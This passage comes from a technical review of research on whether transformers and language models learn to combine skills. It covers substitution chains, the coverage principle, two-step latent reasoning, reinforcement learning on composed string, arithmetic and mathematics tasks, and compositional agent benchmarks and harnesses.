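This is weaker evidence than the experiments with substitutions. Solutions to the same problem may share a lot of code, which would make a new solution easier even for a model that traces programs step by step. Pruthi and colleagues couldn't control the length or structure of the programs, and they don't claim that equivalence is the only cause. Accuracy also improved on a few problems whose solutions weren't in the training, possibly because similar functions appeared elsewhere in the data under other names. The researchers also had to assume that the model's original training didn't include predicting program outputs, which they could check only by measuring its score before fine-tuning.

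### Earlier results on chains of substitutions

In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) had already found a large gap in generalisation between step-by-step and direct models. Each chain had five positions, and each position either applied one of its own four random substitutions or left the input unchanged, giving 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains. A step-by-step transformer handled nearly all of them after training on 30–100 chains, while a direct model failed to generalise even after training on 2,000.

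Transformers that wrote out each step still did not learn to combine functions when trained on each function only by itself, although this training met the condition of compositional support. An older kind of recurrent network failed in the same setting even after training on combinations.

Pruthi and colleagues accept the step-by-step results but offer two explanations for the limited success of the direct models. One is that the reported accuracy covered training chains as well as new ones. This is convincing, because a model that has memorised 2,000 of the 3,125 chains scores 64% on the whole set without generalising. The other is that the do-nothing option created equivalent chains. This doesn't seem to fit the experiment with direct models, where each place had its own substitutions, so moving the do-nothing step also changed which substitutions were in the chain. It would fit a different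 experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, in which all five places shared the same four substitutions and only 1,365 of the 3,125 chains were different tasks, but that experiment used step-by-step models.

One result from Ramesh and colleagues is an exception to the claim that direct models can't handle chains with new overall behaviour. They combined one of 25 substitutions with one of 25 rearrangements of the string's positions. After training on 250 of the 625 chains, a direct model could carry out all of them. Equivalence can't explain this, because changing either part of the chain changes what it does. The model probably succeeds because a substitution affects only which letters occur and a rearrangement affects only where they go. The network can then work out the two changes separately, much as ordinary networks learned to sum modules, and doesn't need the result of one function before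 it applies the other.

A direct model has to compute every intermediate result in a chain of substitutions inside the network. If it has learned function F in an early layer and G in a later one, it can apply F and then G, but applying G first requires another copy of F in a layer after G. Ramesh and colleagues prove that a transformer with as many layers as functions can represent a general solution, but training didn't produce it.

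*Indexing* (2026) describes theoretical results showing that small transformers in which each symbol can draw only on earlier ones need k layers to chain k functions in one version of the task. Without that restriction, a number of layers proportional to log k is enough. These limits matter for long chains, but they can't explain why 12-layer networks fail on chains of two.

### The coverage principle

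In *The Coverage Principle*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) ask which new inputs a network can handle when the chain of functions stays the same. In their basic task, a function f₁ combines the first two input symbols into a hidden intermediate result, and f₂ combines that result with the third symbol to give the answer. Both functions are random tables, so the network can't rely on regularities in them.

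Suppose that training shows the same answer for the inputs (3, 7, 4) and (5, 2, 4). This suggests that the pairs (3, 7) and (5, 2) have the same intermediate result, so we can substitute one for the other. If training also contains (5, 2, 9), we can infer the answer for (3, 7, 9). The *coverage* of a training set is every input that such substitutions can link to a training example. According to the coverage principle, if a learner can generalise only by substitution, its training data don't constrain its answers outside coverage. This is close to true by definition, but whether transformers behave this way has to be tested. They did in Chang and colleagues' experiments, where accuracy on inputs that required an entry of f₁ or f₂ missing from training stayed at 2%, the rate expected from guessing among 50 symbols.

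Pruthi and colleagues say their work differs from this work because they test new tasks rather than new data on a fixed task. For chains of two substitutions, however, the difference largely disappears if we treat the function names as inputs. The argument about A, B, C and D used this kind of substitution, replacing "D applied to m" with "A applied to h". The held-out chains were therefore within coverage, but the direct models still scored 0%.

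One possible reason is that the training data gave too little evidence for each substitution. In the chains of two, at most three other functions can provide evidence that A does to h what D does to m. Chang and colleagues' networks learned faster when more examples supported a substitution. With 50 symbols, 5,000 training examples were enough to put every test input built from familiar table entries within coverage, but the networks needed about 20,000 to get those inputs right.

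Chang and colleagues also measured how much data the networks needed as the number of symbols grew. For the basic task, the required data grew as the number of symbols to the power of 2.26, so doubling the symbols required almost five times as many examples. Their theory predicts a power between 2 and 2.5. Increasing the network from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters didn't change this growth rate, but writing out the intermediate results lowered it. With three functions in a row, doubling the symbols multiplied the required data by about 6 for models that answered directly and 3.4 for models that wrote out each step.

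Another of their tasks goes beyond a simple chain by feeding the second symbol into f₂ as well as f₁. Two pairs with the same intermediate result are then interchangeable only if they also share their second symbol. Direct models failed even after training on nearly all combinations of familiar entries. Very long training raised accuracy to 96%, but the network still represented the same intermediate result differently for each second symbol. Step-by-step models did better but didn't solve the problem completely.

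### Direct answers from language models

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) shows that a transformer can combine two steps without writing out the first, although these experiments might suggest otherwise. The researchers trained a small transformer on questions that require two facts, such as a person's employer and the employer's city. The model learned to answer directly, even with facts that had never been part of a two-step question. This worked only when the researchers changed how the single facts appeared in training, so that the model represented new facts in the same way as the facts it already used for the second step. This fits Pruthi and colleagues' finding that position matters.

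*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught invented facts to Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, a larger model. Without writing out the first step, neither model could combine two invented facts, but both could combine an invented fact with one that was already common knowledge. A well-known fact has probably appeared in many more contexts, which would give it better coverage.

Models of moderate size don't reliably learn this ability from ordinary text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (words and word-pieces). In the test, the models were given three people's birth years and told that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. They then had to answer a question that required both kinds of statement. The largest transformers scored only about 50%, compared with 33%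 for guessing, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added.

Much larger models do better. Redwood Research asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age when he died, and required an immediate answer. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of such two-step questions right and 34% of three-step ones, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. The questions were designed to make memorised answers unlikely, but outsiders can't check which combinations of facts these models saw in training.

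### What this means for older benchmarks

High scores for direct models deserve more suspicion than low ones, because equivalents of test commands in the training data can only make a test easier. In SCAN's random split, for instance, "jump and walk" has the same translation as "walk after jump", so most two-part test commands have an equivalent in training.

Step-by-step results are less vulnerable, as long as the researchers also check the intermediate answers. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* reports that transformers that write out their steps can learn a very large family of logical tasks from few examples, with similar results for arithmetic and translation. Pruthi and colleagues' findings give no reason to doubt this, although changing where the subtasks appear could still cause failures.

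The objection also doesn't apply to the networks that learned to sum modules, because each of their task codes specifies a different task. Pruthi and colleagues studied only functions applied one after another and leave open how equivalence and coverage affect tasks with branches or nested parts.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a stricter test for chains of string functions. It keeps all orderings of the same functions together in either the training set or the test set, so "filter, mode, sort" can't be in one while "sort, filter, mode" is in the other. The researchers also discard an example if any function in its chain leaves the final answer unchanged. But chains made of different functions can still be equivalent. For example, concatenate and union give the same result whenever the two strings have no repeated letters.

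## Language models that learn to combine skills by reinforcement learning

Language models are usually trained in stages. A model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. In the last stage, it attempts problems whose answers a program can check and earns a reward for each correct one. Researchers disagree about whether this stage teaches a model to combine skills it has only used separately or just makes it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. Fu and Liu's results on SCAN-type tasks favoured the second view, since rewards mainly made the model's first answer correct more often.

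In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to separate these possibilities. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024 with 8 billion parameters. The modules are 25 functions that change a string, for instance by removing its vowels or sorting its letters. Each function has a meaningless name such as func_16, so the model can't guess from the name what the function does. The task code is a nested expression such as func_2(func_16(x)), and the combination rule is to apply the innermost function first.

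### Single functions first, then pairs

In the first stage, the model learned all 25 functions one at a time. It wrote ten worked answers to each of 50,000 single-function problems while it could see the function's definition. The researchers kept the correct answers, except those to problems the model always got right, and deleted the definitions. They trained the model on the resulting set of about 116,000 examples, so that it had to recall what each function did from its name. Training a model on its own correct answers is called *rejection fine-tuning*.

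In the second stage, the researchers split the functions into two groups, then trained the model on one and tested it on the other, with all definitions hidden. During training, the model generated 16 answers to each problem and received a reward whenever the final string was correct. The researchers trained one copy of the model only on single functions, another only on pairs, and a third on both.

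The model had been trained on each test function only in isolation, as with "jump" in SCAN. The split also makes it unlikely that the second stage included equivalents of the test chains. Such overlap was the main confound in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments.

| Second stage of training | Chains of two | Chains of three |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Rewards on pairs | 64% | 27% |
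| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

Practice on single functions raised accuracy on single test functions to about 90%, but it didn't teach the model to chain them. Practice on pairs did, and the model could then solve some longer chains too. Its accuracy still fell steeply with length, from 64% on pairs to 27% on chains of three and about 15% on chains of four. If its errors on each function were independent, 64% on pairs would imply 80% accuracy per function, which would give 51% on chains of three.

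Yuan and colleagues also used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to sort the answers to three-function problems by type of error. Before the second stage, more than half the answers ignored all but one function, and over 35% misread how the functions were nested. The proportions were similar after rewards on single functions and after rejection fine-tuning on pairs. After rewards on pairs, no answers ignored all but one function. The largest category, at 55%, was then answers that followed the right plan but misapplied a function. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found a similar difficulty in models that learn from examples in their input. These models have to recognise that a task is a combination and match each skill to the right step.

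The first stage of training may have caused some of these errors. Llama had presumably seen many nested function calls in code before the experiment. It then trained on 116,000 answers that each used a single function, which could have given it a habit of stopping after one. Rewards on pairs of functions may have worked partly by breaking this habit, rather than by teaching the model what nesting means. Testing the original model on nested functions with visible definitions would show how much of the skill it already had.

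### Rewards compared with imitation

Yuan and colleagues concluded from the low scores for rejection fine-tuning that both the pairs and the reward are essential. The comparison is fairly close, because both methods used the same pair problems and learned from the model's own answers. But rejection fine-tuning learns only from correct answers, which an earlier version of the model produced in a large batch. Reward training uses new answers throughout and also makes incorrect ones less likely.

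That difference could matter a lot for a model that tends to ignore one of the functions. Skipping a function still gives the right string whenever that function would have changed nothing, as when a model skips the step of removing vowels from "rhythm". Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on these lucky answers, so it learns to skip the function. Reward training also reinforces skipping on those problems, but discourages it on all the problems where it gives the wrong string.

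He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that models trained with rewards did better on problems larger than those in training than models trained by imitation, even when the demonstrations were perfect. The tasks were operations such as inserting and deleting items in a list, for which a program can write out a correct solution step by step. Models that imitated these solutions did well on problems of the sizes they had trained on but much worse on larger ones.

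### A new ability or better odds

The argument that rewards only sharpen existing abilities relies on *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In earlier studies, the gap between models with and without reward training narrowed as k increased. This suggested that the original models could already find the same solutions if given enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern for chains of one or two functions. But for chains of five, the gap between the model trained on chains of one and two functions and the first-stage model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. They took this as clear evidence of a new skill.

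Greater reliability could produce the same pattern. Suppose, for example, that training raises the model's probability of handling each function correctly from 20% to 70%, and that its errors are independent.

| | Chains of two | Chains of five |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, before training | 4% | 0.03% |
| One attempt, after training | 49% | 17% |
| 1,000 attempts, before training | nearly 100% | 27% |
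| 1,000 attempts, after training | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With more attempts, the gap disappears for chains of two but grows from 17 to 73 points for chains of five. A widening gap therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned a new kind of step. The change in its errors is better evidence, since it shows that the model stopped ignoring functions. On long chains, the distinction matters little in practice, because a model that succeeds once in 3,000 attempts doesn't really have the ability yet.

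### From strings to arithmetic

Yuan and colleagues then tested whether practice with strings helps on *Countdown*, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They taught a new copy of the model the basics of Countdown by rejection fine-tuning, then rewarded it only on the string functions. On puzzles with three numbers, accuracy was about 17% without reward training, 20% after rewards on single string functions, and 35% after rewards on singles and pairs. On puzzles with four numbers, the model rewarded on singles and pairs reached about 6%, and the others were close to zero. A model that had practised string pairs but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

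So some of what the model learned from pairs applied beyond strings, but it helped only when the model already had the skills for the new task. The model might have learned a general method for combining results, or just a tendency to keep going until every step is done, either of which would help with Countdown.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied reward training on Countdown itself. They represented each solution as a tree, in which every branch is a smaller calculation that other solutions can reuse. The numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5, for example, can make 15 in at least three ways:

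| Solution | Structure |
|---|---|
| (4 × 5) − (2 + 3) | balanced, with two separate calculations joined at the end |
| ((2 + 3) × 4) − 5 | left-heavy, with each result on the left of the next operation |
| 5 × (4 − (3 − 2)) | right-heavy, with each result on the right of the next operation |

Models learned shallow, balanced structures before deep, unbalanced ones. They also generalised to puzzles with more numbers and to tree shapes absent from training, which suggests that they were reusing the smaller calculations. Right-heavy solutions remained fragile even compared with others of the same depth, possibly because a model writes from left to right. In the right-heavy example, it has to write "5 ×" before working out the rest, while in the left-heavy one it can start with a complete calculation and extend it. Two puzzles with the same number of terms can therefore differ considerably in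 difficulty, so length alone is a poor measure of how hard a combination is.

### Two skills that have to merge

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion about reward training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 1,000 mathematical problems. Some of these problems needed one skill and some needed another, while the test problems needed both.

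One pair of skills was finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The combined task was to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The first factors into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and the second into (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. A solver has to realise that polynomials can have common divisors, as numbers do, and that it can find them by factoring.

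Training often raised accuracy on the separate skills above 69%. Accuracy on one type of geometry problem rose nearly 70 points from 13%. But accuracy on the combined problems barely changed in most of the five settings, and it didn't improve at all on the polynomial task. The largest gains were 7.5 and 15 points, each for a different pair of skills. When Sun and colleagues replaced one skill in these pairs with a similar one, the gain shrank considerably, and replacing both often removed or reversed it. They concluded that rewards can help models combine skills only if the skills are closely related and well practised.

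The model didn't learn all the skills well, and its accuracy on pattern-matching problems reached only 22%. Failure on a combination that includes a poorly learned skill is weak evidence that the model can't combine skills. This objection doesn't apply to pairs where the model did well on both skills.

Yuan and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the training in *OMEGA* never rewarded the model for combining anything. Their own model trained only on single functions wasn't rewarded for combining them either, and it also failed. But the two tests also differ. A nested expression specifies which functions to apply and in what order, whereas Sun and colleagues deliberately chose problems that the model can't solve by applying one skill after the other. The model has to discover how the skills fit together, which is different for each pair. Practice on some merged problems might therefore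 help less with new ones than practice on pairs of string functions helps with longer chains.

### When longer chains are too hard to start with

In a third study, practice on combinations was not enough by itself. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 10. Results above 10 wrap around, so 7 + 10 is 6. Each problem replaces the numbers with arbitrary symbols so the model can't rely on sums it has memorised.

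A composed problem uses the answer to one part in the next. For example, the first part might ask which number gives 5 when multiplied by 5 (1), and the second which number gives 1 when added to the first answer (0). The researchers trained two versions of the model to imitate worked solutions. Both versions were trained on ordinary problems with two to five steps, but only one was also trained on composed problems with two parts. The researchers then trained both versions with rewards on problems with three to five parts. The version already trained on two-part problems improved substantially, while the other didn't improve at all.

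Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded that rewards can extend a model's ability to combine skills but can't create it. Their main experiment suggests something similar about methods for solving a single problem. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a calculation, which is easiest by working forwards. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which is easiest by working backwards. The models first imitated one or both methods on problems of two to five steps, then received rewards on problems of the same length or longer. The table shows their accuracy on problems of six to nine steps.

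| Methods in the demonstrations | Before rewards | After rewards on 2–5 steps | After rewards on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both, chosen at random | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both methods learned within about 40 training steps to match each one to the right type of problem. The models that knew only one method became very good at the type it suited but made no progress on the other. Rewards therefore selected and strengthened methods the model already had. Strengthening them also required longer problems, since practice on the original lengths slightly lowered the single-method models' scores.

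### What the training data explain

The three studies become easier to reconcile when we compare what their models practised.

| Model and task | Before rewards | Practice with rewards | Result on combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, strings | single functions | single functions | near 0% on chains of three |
| 8 billion, strings | single functions | pairs | 27% on chains of three |
| 7 billion, mathematics | no special preparation | two skills separately | little or no gain in most settings |
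| 1.5 billion, arithmetic | single problems | problems with three to five parts | no gain |
| 1.5 billion, arithmetic | single and two-part problems | problems with three to five parts | substantial gain |

The simplest explanation is that a model learns to combine skills if its training includes combinations. This fits every row except the fourth, where all the rewarded problems were combinations but the model learned nothing from them.

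Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, state a condition that could account for the exception. Rewards can strengthen a useful step only if the model sometimes takes that step already and succeeds more often when it does. Suppose that a model takes the step in a share p of its attempts, that taking it raises the probability of success by Δ, and that the overall probability of success is r. The step's share among successful attempts is then higher than its share among all attempts by

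p(1 − p)Δ / r.

For example, a model might pass its first result on to the second part in 20% of attempts, succeeding 60% of the time when it does and 5% of the time when it doesn't. Its overall success rate is 16%, and 75% of its successes come from attempts that passed the result on, so rewarding successes will strongly encourage this step. If the model never passes the result on, there are no such successes to reward.

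The string model met this condition. Its accuracy on chains of three was already about 5% when the second stage began, and it practised on the easier chains of two. The arithmetic model had to start on problems with at least three parts. If it couldn't carry an answer from one part to the next, most of its successes would be lucky guesses. A random guess is right one time in 11, so at least one in a set of eight is correct 53% of the time, and training then rewards whatever faulty reasoning came before it.

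This seems to me the most likely explanation, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The arithmetic model was about a fifth of the size and practised on 1,024 problems instead of 50,000. The obvious test is to reward it on two-part problems without demonstrating any. If it learned to solve these and could then solve longer ones, the results would no longer conflict. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say that their finding is in tension with the earlier one, and that some composed demonstrations appear essential in their setting.

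### Skills that meet in new ways

Even a model that has already imitated combinations benefits much more from rewards on combinations than from rewards on single skills. Kong and colleagues showed this with 24 of the earlier string functions. They trained a model to imitate solutions to chains of three functions, then trained it with rewards for 300 steps. Its accuracy on unseen chains of four rose from 4.8% to 14.8% with rewards on single functions, and to 42.6% with rewards on chains of three.

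They added a second kind of module, a *routing mechanism*, that selects which earlier results each step receives. For instance, the third step might use only the first result, or the first and second joined together. A model that has learned every function in a task can still fail by sending a result to the wrong step.

The theory requires a *local witness* for every connection between modules in a new task, meaning that training has included a compatible example of that connection. For example, if training includes removing vowels and then sorting, as well as sorting and then repeating, the model has seen both connections in the new chain "remove vowels, sort, repeat". The theorem shows that when every connection has a local witness, the learned parts fit together without contradiction, provided that the model has correctly identified those parts.

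To test how much these connections matter, the researchers removed eight functions from the reward stage, although the model had already seen them in the imitation stage. Accuracy fell on chains containing those functions. Adding the functions back one at a time did little for longer chains, but adding chains that contained them restored much of the lost accuracy. The same was true of a routing mechanism, where short chains worked better than long ones.

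The earlier string experiment shows that a model can sometimes do without such examples. The model got 64% of the test pairs right, even though the functions in them had never occurred in any chain during the experiment. These functions all take a string and return one, so a model that has learned to pass a string from one function to another can do the same with unfamiliar combinations. But none of the test functions appeared in the reward stage, so the result doesn't show how much better the model would have done with functions it had practised in pairs. Kong and colleagues' results suggest the difference could be large.

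Models generalised best when the reward stage used entirely different combinations from the imitation stage, and worst when it used only combinations they had already imitated. Leaving four functions out of the imitation stage lowered final accuracy on unfamiliar chains of three from 55% to 36%, but on familiar ones only from 98% to 96%. Some of the unfamiliar chains may be easier than they appear, because the split allows them to be equivalent to familiar ones, for example when they add the same prefix and suffix in the opposite order.

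### Why practice on single steps falls short

He and colleagues compared practice on single and combined operations more broadly. Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion parameters. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to give [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained models on problems of size 5 to 10 and tested them on sizes up to 30.

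Practice on single operations helped slightly when tasks only repeated one operation, but little or not at all when tasks mixed insertions and deletions. Two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, also gained little or nothing on mixed tasks. The difference between practising single operations and practising composed tasks was greatest when a task required merging the results of several separate calculations. Models trained on single steps performed those steps almost perfectly, but their accuracy on the whole task quickly fell to near zero as the task got longer. Practice on composed tasks helped in all three cases, and it taught single operations about as well as practising them directly.

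The models all trained for the same number of steps, which gave composed practice an advantage because a ten-operation task exercises a skill ten times and a single-operation task only once. But the extra practice alone probably can't explain the merging result, since the models were already nearly perfect at the single steps.

He and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the asymmetry. The probability that a model fails a composed task is at most

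C × ε,

where ε is its error rate on single steps and C measures how well the single-step training covers the situations that arise in composed tasks. With the best possible coverage, C equals the number of steps. An error rate of 1% then guarantees a failure rate of no more than 30% on a 30-step task.

The guarantee becomes useless if coverage is poor. Suppose one situation makes up 0.1% of single-step training but 10% of the steps in composed tasks. A model that always fails in that situation and nowhere else scores 99.9% on single steps. If situations arise independently, only 4% of 30-step tasks avoid this one, so the model fails the other 96%. Merging adds another problem because the model may have several possible next steps at once, which never happens in single-step training.

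A model can learn single skills from whole tasks more safely than it can learn whole tasks from single skills. If a wrong first step always ruins the task, a model that completes 90% of composed tasks must get at least 90% of first steps right. This argument covers only the situations in which composed tasks begin, and it doesn't apply to skills that are missing from both kinds of training. When test tasks required additional skills, such as handling points in several dimensions, practice on composed tasks helped only modestly.

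A small experiment on requests that require calls to software functions showed the same asymmetry. Training on requests that needed several calls worked well for both kinds of request, while training on requests that needed one call didn't transfer well to those that needed several.

### Composed mathematics problems

*Composition-RL* (2026) applies this approach to existing mathematics problems by making the answer to one problem part of the next. The researchers trained models on composed problems with two parts and tested them on problems with three. They trained the comparison models with rewards on the original, separate problems. Each score is an average over eight attempts.

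| Parameters in the model | Rewards on separate problems | Rewards on two-part problems | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% | 29.1 |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% | 27.3 |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% | 10.3 |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% | 19.9 |

Every model improved, but the gains didn't rise or fall steadily with model size, and the 30-billion-parameter model did worse than the 14-billion one under both kinds of training. All four models are small by 2026 standards, so we can't use these scores to judge the strongest current models.

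Composed problems may help for reasons other than practice in combining skills. They are harder than the originals, and the arithmetic experiments showed that harder practice can improve a method the model already has. They also make a reward for the final answer more informative, because the model usually has to get the first part right to receive it. Comparing them with uncombined problems of equal difficulty would help isolate the effect of combining.

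The scores for separate problems are also far higher than the near-zero results on string chains. An ordinary mathematics problem requires a model to carry results from one step to another, so training on single problems includes a good deal of practice in combining skills. By contrast, a model that has practised only isolated operations usually needs some training on combinations as well.

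## Robots and software agents given combined tasks

An agent that works in software or moves objects has to choose its own actions, and each one changes the conditions for the next. In a composed mathematics problem, the parts come in a fixed order, and a mistake in one part spoils only the answer. In 2023, Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues tested language-model agents with CompWoB, a benchmark that joins basic web tasks into longer ones. An agent might be able to fill in a form and find a link as separate tasks but fail when one instruction combines them. As *CompoWorld* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result, strong performance on the individual tasks did not reliably carry over to their combinations.

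Errors accumulate in combined tasks, as they do in long chains of functions, so a lower score alone doesn't show that an agent has trouble combining tasks. A score well below what independent errors would produce suggests that the combination adds a difficulty of its own. Even then, the agent may have misunderstood the goal, chosen the wrong order of steps, or carried out a good plan badly.

### Tasks that run across several services

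Yang and colleagues asked whether agents improve when they train on combined tasks. Their modules are 448 services they built to simulate applications such as email, calendars and databases. The services have 10,130 tools in total, each of which performs a single operation, such as sending a message. A task might require the agent to find overdue tickets in a database, look up the correct response in a manual, and email the managers and customers. Each action changes only the service it belongs to, so the agent must carry information from one service to another itself.

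A coding agent writes each service from a published description of its tools, writes a set of tests for it, and repairs the code until it passes. A separate session then writes harder tests from the description alone, because the first tests may miss the same cases as the code. The system doesn't rely on the code for any tool that fails. If a tool is too difficult to program reliably, a language model predicts its output instead.

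To create a task, the system picks five services and takes a random walk of 7 to 12 visits among them. Each service on the walk needs information that the agent can get only from the one before. The walk has to return to at least one service because something in between has made its earlier information out of date. A coding agent turns the walk into a scenario with an instruction and a list of requirements, then solves the task to confirm that a solution exists. An automatic check has to accept this solution, but it also accepts others that reach the required result. There are about 147 billion ways to choose five of the 448 services, although many won't make a sensible task.

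The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, to imitate 3,000 successful attempts, then trained it with rewards on 1,000 tasks. The reward weights each requirement by its failure rate plus 0.01, so requirements that the model usually misses count for more. If seven of eight attempts update a record but only one sends the required notification, the record has a weight of 0.135 and the notification 0.885. An attempt that only updates the record then earns 0.13 instead of the 0.5 it would earn with equal weights. Most of the improvement came from imitation, and training with rewards added only 1.2 points on average across eight benchmarks.

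On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows across several applications, the share of tasks completed rose from 10.3% to 32.3%. GPT-5.4 completed 27.7%, and Qwen3.8-27B, a newer general model, completed 38.5%. With partial credit, the trained model's average score was 72.7%. A model that met each requirement 73% of the time would complete only 28% of workflows with four independent requirements. Many of the remaining failures may therefore be ordinary errors that accumulate.

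A more direct test of combined practice compared two copies of the model, each of which imitated 1,000 examples.

| Training examples | AutomationBench | Customer support for a bank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 10.7% |
| 1,000 tasks within single services | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 tasks across services | 33.3% | 17.5% |

This resembles the result with string functions, where practice on single functions didn't teach a model to chain them. But a task across five services is also longer and harder than a task within one, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of combining. Increasing the number of combined examples from 1,000 to 3,000 didn't improve the AutomationBench score.

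The workflows in the benchmarks were new to the model, but the benchmarks didn't hold out combinations of their services. An agent might therefore succeed because a workflow resembles one from training, or fail because it includes an unfamiliar application. The scores also don't separate agents that misunderstood an instruction from agents that did the right things in the wrong order.

### The model and its harness

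A *harness* is the software around a language model that controls what text the model receives and carries out the model's actions. Many harnesses add every action and result to a single prompt, which keeps growing. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies an alternative called a *recursive language model*, which keeps a long text outside the prompt. The main model writes short programs that split the text, send the pieces to fresh copies of the model, and collect the answers. Each copy receives a short input like those in its training, even if the whole text is far longer than any of them.

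A 30-billion-parameter model was trained with rewards on short versions of six tasks, then tested on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Without a harness, the model often earned higher rewards in training but did worse on the long versions. With a recursive harness, its rewards on the long versions closely followed its rewards on the short ones.

The reason depended on the task. A program can answer questions about paths through a network of points, so a harness that only ran code also generalised well. Other tasks required judging each of many pieces of text, and for those the calls to fresh copies of the model were important. A standard coding-agent harness could also make such calls, but the model learned to use it in ways that didn't scale, such as reading a fixed portion of the data.

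In three further tests, the content of the task changed but the method for solving it stayed the same. For example, one model was trained to sort questions into categories and then tested on recognising spam. The recursive harness again generalised best.

On eight harder benchmarks, the harness's effect on average scores depended on the model, so the earlier results may not mean that the harness alone does the combining.

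| | 30-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Recursive harness, no further training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| Harness, after rewards on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| Harness, after rewards on artificial tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| Harness, after imitation on artificial tasks | – | 58.5 |

The 27-billion-parameter model is smaller than the older model but stronger. The harness helped it considerably, but made the older model perform worse until that model had learned to use the harness. So a harness can make it possible to divide the task well, but the model still has to choose a good division.

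For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a separate public portion of the data and asked it to find a program that could solve the task. Claude then created artificial tasks with different content that the same program could solve. The trained model had therefore already seen the methods it needed for the test, though not the test content. The 12.4-point gain from imitation on these artificial tasks shows that a model can learn to apply a method found for it, but not that it could have found the method itself.

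The researchers also tested combinations of whole tasks by joining 87 tasks, which the model trained by imitation solved 97.5% of the time, in random sequences of four. The model had two attempts at each task and had to answer correctly to receive the next. If errors were independent, it should have completed at least 90% of the sequences, but it completed 55.2% (95% confidence interval about ±2 points). Selecting tasks that the model had already solved probably made the 97.5% a little too high, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

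The model had trained on single tasks, but by default it worked through all four in one growing history. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered its score to 47.2%, while training it to do so raised the score to 77.5%. The same training lowered the score of the original 27-billion-parameter model, which had not first learned the individual tasks, from 19.3% to 9.9%. The model evidently needed both the individual skills and practice with the rule for combining them.

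### Repeating a goal

*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that plays Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. A language model picks a subgoal, and a much smaller network tries to reach it by choosing individual moves. Once the small network can reliably collect wood, for example, the language model can use "collect wood" as a single step in a harder plan. Another network estimates which goals are within reach from the current situation, and the language model mostly chooses from those.

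The agent trained on collecting one piece of wood and was tested on collecting two or four pieces. The researchers compared it with FuN, BOSS and POAD. FuN also has a planner, but it describes subgoals with lists of numbers instead of words. BOSS uses a fixed language model to chain skills that it first learns from demonstrations. In POAD, the language model chooses every elementary action. The last column shows the success rate we would expect for four pieces if each piece were an independent attempt.

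| Method | One piece | Two pieces | Four pieces | Four, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERAKLES | 92% | 92% | 91% | 72% |
| FuN | 73% | 35% | 8% | 28% |
| BOSS | 88% | 72% | 55% | 60% |
| POAD | 80% | 41% | 7% | 41% |

HERAKLES hardly declined, so its failures can't have been independent. They may have happened mostly in worlds where wood was hard to reach. If so, an agent that had found one piece could usually collect more. BOSS declined about as much as independent errors would predict, while FuN and POAD declined much further, so longer goals must have caused them additional trouble. These are averages over five training runs, and POAD's results varied so much between runs that the size of its decline is uncertain.

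Repetition is an easy kind of combination because the agent doesn't have to work out an order. Two other tests came closer to separating the possible errors. All four methods still worked when the researchers replaced a verb with a synonym, as in "acquire wood", so the new wording caused little difficulty. In the other test, the agent had to make a wooden sword, which requires the same preparation as a wooden pickaxe but a different final action. HERAKLES succeeded 47% of the time on the familiar pickaxe and 40% on the sword. POAD's success rate fell from 75% to zero, probably because it had learned to make a pickaxe as one indivisible routine.

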